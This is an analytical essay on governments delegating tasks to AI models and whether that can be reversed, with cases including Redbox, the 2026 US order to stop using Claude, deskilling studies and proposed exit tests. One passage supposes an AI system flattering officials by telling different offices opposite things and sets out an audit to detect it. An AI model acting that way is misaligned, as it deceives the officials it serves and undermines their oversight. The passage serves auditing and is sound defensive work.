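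Spiro also looked for the opposite effect, in which people absorb a model's errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, the users' collective forecast did move towards what the models would later predict. But after allowing for the fact that both were moving towards the truth, Spiro found no clear influence. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The "after" forecasts could also date from as early as February 2023, when few people regularly used a chatbot. Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who easily beat all three models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The result is somewhat reassuring about experts who track their own errors, but most officials have no such record.

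### Comparing outputs across offices

A shared tilt is easier to audit than thousands of individual tilts, because an auditor who finds it once has found it everywhere. Suppose the differences between a careful official's own drafts and those of the model with a tilt of 0.1 vary for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. In one office with 20 cases, the average difference has a standard error of 0.22, so the tilt is too small to detect. If an auditor pools the cases from 20 such offices, 400 out of a million, the standard error falls to 0.05 and a tilt of 0.1 becomes large enough to take seriously.

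Finding biased officials takes more work in total than finding a biased model. Four cases per official are enough to show a tilt of 1 just as clearly, but with 2,000 officials that means 8,000 checks, followed by many awkward conversations with those found to be biased. Correcting the model might take one change to its instructions or a switch of supplier. However, instructions do not always work, as Röttger and colleagues found when they told a model to preserve the writer's position.

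All of this depends on someone who can see outputs from many offices. AlgorithmWatch argues that anyone who reviews one document at a time cannot see the risk of chatbots converging on similar but skewed answers, and that safeguards "must compare AI use across users." The official guidance it reviewed generally tells officials to check outputs, but not how to find bias that fact-checking misses. Much chatbot use is also undocumented, which leaves nothing to compare. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and what checks they made. Auditors would also have to repeat their checks after each model update.

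If an AI system flattered officials by giving half the offices one answer and the other half the opposite, an average across offices would not show it. To detect this, an auditor would send the same question on behalf of different ministers, changing only the name or the stated opinion, and check whether the system's account of the evidence changed. The test is easy to run because it needs no real cases and no access to anyone's prompts.

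Some of the reference summaries also have to come from officials working without a model, because a second model used as the auditor may share the first one's bias. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked as correct the mistakes it would have made. If every available model puts cost before hygiene, an automated audit will show only that the summaries agree.

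## Whether delegated authority can be taken back

An audit like that needs officials who can still summarise 9,000 replies without a model. If a ministry has none left, it can't check the tool, and nobody could carry out an order from the minister to have people sort the bottle replies again.

A government can reverse a delegation to AI in three ways. It can replace the supplier, so that another company's model does the same work. It can withdraw the tool, so that officials lose access to a particular program. Or it can return the task to people. When the task is writing a summary, only the third option lets officials decide again what to put first. Switching models shows that a ministry can choose between suppliers, but it doesn't show that its staff could do the work without one.

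### Where Redbox's work went

The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team, built Redbox, an AI assistant for the British civil service. In 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who each sent about five messages a week on average. DSIT's *Redbox*, the science and technology department's public record of the tool, lists summarising and redrafting among its uses and notes that officials could choose which language model to use. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* adds that staff drafted briefing notes with it.

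The i.AI team retired its Redbox code in December 2025, as commercial assistants spread through the civil service, but the trade department kept its own version. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), written by that version's builders, explains why. After two years of changes for the department's users, it had little in common with the original, so they renamed it and carried on. According to Apolitical's *DBT Assist*, its tasks now include checking the quality of submissions, the papers that ask ministers for decisions. Checking submissions is closer to a minister's decision than most redrafting is.

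In the trade department, the work stayed with an AI tool. Nobody seems to have counted how many users elsewhere went back to reading and drafting without AI, but probably few did, since a commercial assistant was available.

Redbox still partly supports the ordinary-administration view. A government dropped a tool that thousands of officials used, without a crisis and without needing a supplier's permission. But the withdrawal was easy largely because officials had other AI tools, so it is poor evidence that they could have managed without AI.

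### The order to stop using Claude

The US government attempted a much larger withdrawal in 2026, with little preparation. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, as a law firm's summary explains (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

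On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported a six-month phase-out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a permanent ban on all federal agencies using Anthropic's products and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

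Civilian agencies reacted within days. About 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products, and a spokesman said that moving them to alternatives had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, as Reuters reported in The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Thousands of diplomats and other staff could still use it for summarising and drafting, but the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026).

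The Pentagon found Claude much harder to replace. In March, officials and contractors told Reuters that certifying a replacement for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Maven, which the company Palantir runs for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff were deliberately slow to switch. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle.

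In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that about 90 per cent of classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's products and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about five weeks after the original deadline. Several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, and that it had been part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael and these sources cannot both be right about Maven unless they meant different parts of it.

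The courts reached different conclusions about two designations. In March, Lin (2026), a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the orders but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That ruling let the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is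 Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

By December 2026 the ban had held at the Pentagon and failed almost everywhere else. Asked in November whether his department used Claude at all, Michael said, "Not for sort of war activities", in a CNBC interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer does not rule out other uses. The General Services Administration had signed a new agreement that gives agencies a 40 per cent discount. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. These are the company's own figures, and the growth may look dramatic because it started from a small base, but that year included the president's order to stop permanently. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端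 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's cybersecurity model, on Amazon's cloud for the US government.

### Who had power over whom

The dispute is good evidence that a supplier's power over a government has limits. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but it could not force the Pentagon to remain a customer. Rival companies were ready to take the work, and the department was willing to accept delay and expense to get its way.

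The supplier's power while the contract lasted was harder to judge. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. But Lin found that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". An official who reads only the model's summaries has little chance of knowing how much power the supplier has, since even judges who had the evidence disagreed.

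The state's power over the supplier also grew. Seventeen former national security officials warned that the appeals ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might drop a restriction before anyone in government objected to it. That would make it easier for political leaders to get the models they want, but it would not help an official find out how those models frame her briefings.

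Officials resisted the president's order, much as Truman predicted they would, but this time they did so to protect the AI model. People who fear that AI will remove the friction in a bureaucracy may not have expected officials to use that friction to keep an AI tool. A future minister who wants to return a task to people could face similar resistance, because the staff who would have to do the work may be the most reluctant to take it back.

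Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several would make it easier to leave a supplier, and one State Department source said that the order had vindicated StateChat's design, which allowed for more than one model. But this design also means that staff never have to work without AI, because they can switch to another model as soon as one is withdrawn. Officials could therefore forget how to do the work themselves, even if their department became very good at changing suppliers.

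The outcomes so far look like this:

| Case | What stopped | What did the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trade department's Redbox | i.AI's original code | The department's own AI tools |
| StateChat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury coding | Anthropic's products | OpenAI's and Google's tools |
| Federal personnel office, drafting and summaries | An early trial of Claude | Presumably staff, who had barely started to delegate |
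| Some data searches at the Pentagon | Claude | Staff using Excel, in March 2026 |

The Excel case is the clearest example of a task going back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were now searching by hand through large datasets they used to query with Claude. The official called the change wasteful, but it is reassuring that staff could still do the work. However, they had been using Claude for at most a year or two. A reversal after ten years would be much more informative, because many of the people who remembered the old method would have retired.

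In another example, closer to the bottle minister's position, someone who had seen a demonstration of Maven told the BBC that officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT would change which model influenced the brief, but the commander would still be reading a page that a model had helped to write.

### What returning a task would take

Suppose the environment ministry decides to sort consultation replies by hand again. At three minutes each, 9,000 replies would take 450 hours. Nine officials, each spending 25 hours a week on them, would need two weeks, and three officials would need six.

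That is manageable for one consultation. But the tool has reduced the work each consultation takes, and the ministry may now run 20 of this size every year, which would take 9,000 hours by hand. Three officials working 44 weeks a year have 3,300 hours, enough for about seven. To stop using the tool, the minister would have to either triple the number of officials who sort replies or consult the public less often. Campaigners used to frequent consultations might well object to having fewer, even if they disliked the tool.

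The new officials would also need someone to teach them. If an experienced sorter can train two recruits in six months, a ministry with three sorters can have nine after six months, and a ministry with one can have nine after a year if its first recruits help train the next. A ministry with none has to find a retired official or work out the method again, so losing the last experienced sorter does far more damage than losing the first six.

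Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the US government that year and about 68,000 had joined. The administration wanted a smaller workforce, so it offered people a way to resign and restricted hiring. Most of the reduction was not replacement by AI, and the totals do not identify anyone whose work went to a model.

When an agency wants to take a task back, though, it hardly matters why its staff left. If its best analysts accepted the resignation offer, it can't give them the work again, whether or not a chatbot does it now. In the American case, many of the staff cuts came before delegation, rather than after it as the accumulation view predicts, and a short-staffed agency then had more reason to delegate.

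### Whether people lose the skill

Some of the best evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it.

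The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a heavier workload or different patients, may have caused part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and among experienced specialists. The accumulation view would hold even if the effect took longer to appear.

A separate danger is that recruits never learn the skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. On a later exam, which everyone took without a chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than those students. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The junior official who sorts replies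 is also supposed to be learning what shopkeepers worry about and how they put it. If a model gives him a finished summary, he may learn less, as the students with the ordinary chatbot did.

Both studies examined tasks that differ from ministry work. Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual judgement and school mathematics has correct answers, while summarising a consultation requires judgement about what to emphasise. The Los Angeles caseworkers are more comparable to ministry staff, but their trial did not test them again after the chatbot was removed. A government could find out whether its own staff lose skills by testing them before they receive an assistant and again a year later, with the assistant switched off. It would need a comparison group that had never used an assistant, because people also forget things without one.

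### The comparison with outsourcing

Defenders of the ordinary-administration view can reply that governments have taken work back before. In England and Wales, the government handed much of the supervision of offenders to private companies in the mid-2010s. The results were poor, and in 2021 it brought the work back into the public service. Australia abandoned Robodebt and repaid people. Ministers can admit a mistake and rebuild, although this usually takes years and a lot of money.

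The comparison is fair on political will but weaker on practical capacity. When the British government ended the probation contracts, thousands of the companies' staff moved to the public service and brought their skills with them. A government that ends an AI contract gets no staff. It may get the prompts and logs, if the contract requires it, and those would help someone who already knew the job.

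Failure also gave these governments a reason to act, which they would not have had under the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues describe. A consultation tool could put cost before hygiene for ten years without ever giving anyone a reason to withdraw it, and by the time a minister wanted a second opinion, the staff experienced in sorting responses would have left.

### Keeping a way back

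Several fairly simple steps could help a government keep the ability to take tasks back, but there is little direct evidence that any of them work.

**Regular unassisted work.** The ministry could sort one of its 20 consultations each year entirely by hand, which would take 450 hours. Junior officials would get practice, and auditors would get a summary that no model had influenced. But the doctors in the Polish study still did some examinations without AI after it was introduced, and they found fewer growths in those examinations than they had before. Doing a little work unaided may therefore not be enough, and nobody yet knows how much would be.

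Managers may also want staff to use AI on all their work. One Pentagon official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had "run it through AI at least once". The official reasonably wanted them to learn a new skill, but a team under that rule gets no practice finishing work without a model.

A ministry could run an exit test by switching off every AI tool in one team for a week and seeing what stopped working. The main drawback would be delay, so it should avoid the week before a budget. Such a test might have helped the Pentagon, whose leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic only when they faced losing access, as Ma (2026) describes in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. The test has to cover every model, or staff will switch to another one. Staff would also be tempted to get around the test with personal subscriptions. One US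 official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems.

An exit test shows only whether people can finish the work. To judge how well they do it, the ministry would have to compare the week's summaries with earlier ones, preferably without telling the assessors which was which.

Keeping records of delegated tasks is the cheapest measure, and the 2026 ban showed why it is needed. Agencies had to work out where they were using Claude, and their public inventories were unreliable. The Treasury's did not mention Claude. The health department told its technology chiefs to start by finding out which systems depended on Anthropic.

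A useful record would name the task as well as the tool. DSIT's entry for Redbox mentions summarisation, but a minister who wanted to take work back would need to know whose letters the tool had summarised, for which decision, and who had done that work before. She would also need the headings and instructions those people had used. A ministry could record this in a page or two per task when it delegates the work, while the people who used to do it are still there to ask.

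A delegation could end automatically after, say, two years unless someone made a case for renewing it. This would add little work, but recent experience with deadlines is discouraging. The Pentagon missed its own deadline by weeks, even though the president and the defence secretary supported it. An expiry date on a contract also mostly makes officials think about the price. When the government's earlier discount deal with Anthropic, already extended once, came close to expiring again, officials replaced it with a broader one, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

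An expiry date would probably work better if renewal depended on passing an exit test. To keep the sorting tool for another two years, the environment ministry would first have to sort one consultation without it. If it failed, it would have to train people before it could renew. It would also discover the problem while it still had a working tool and perhaps one official who remembered how to sort the replies.
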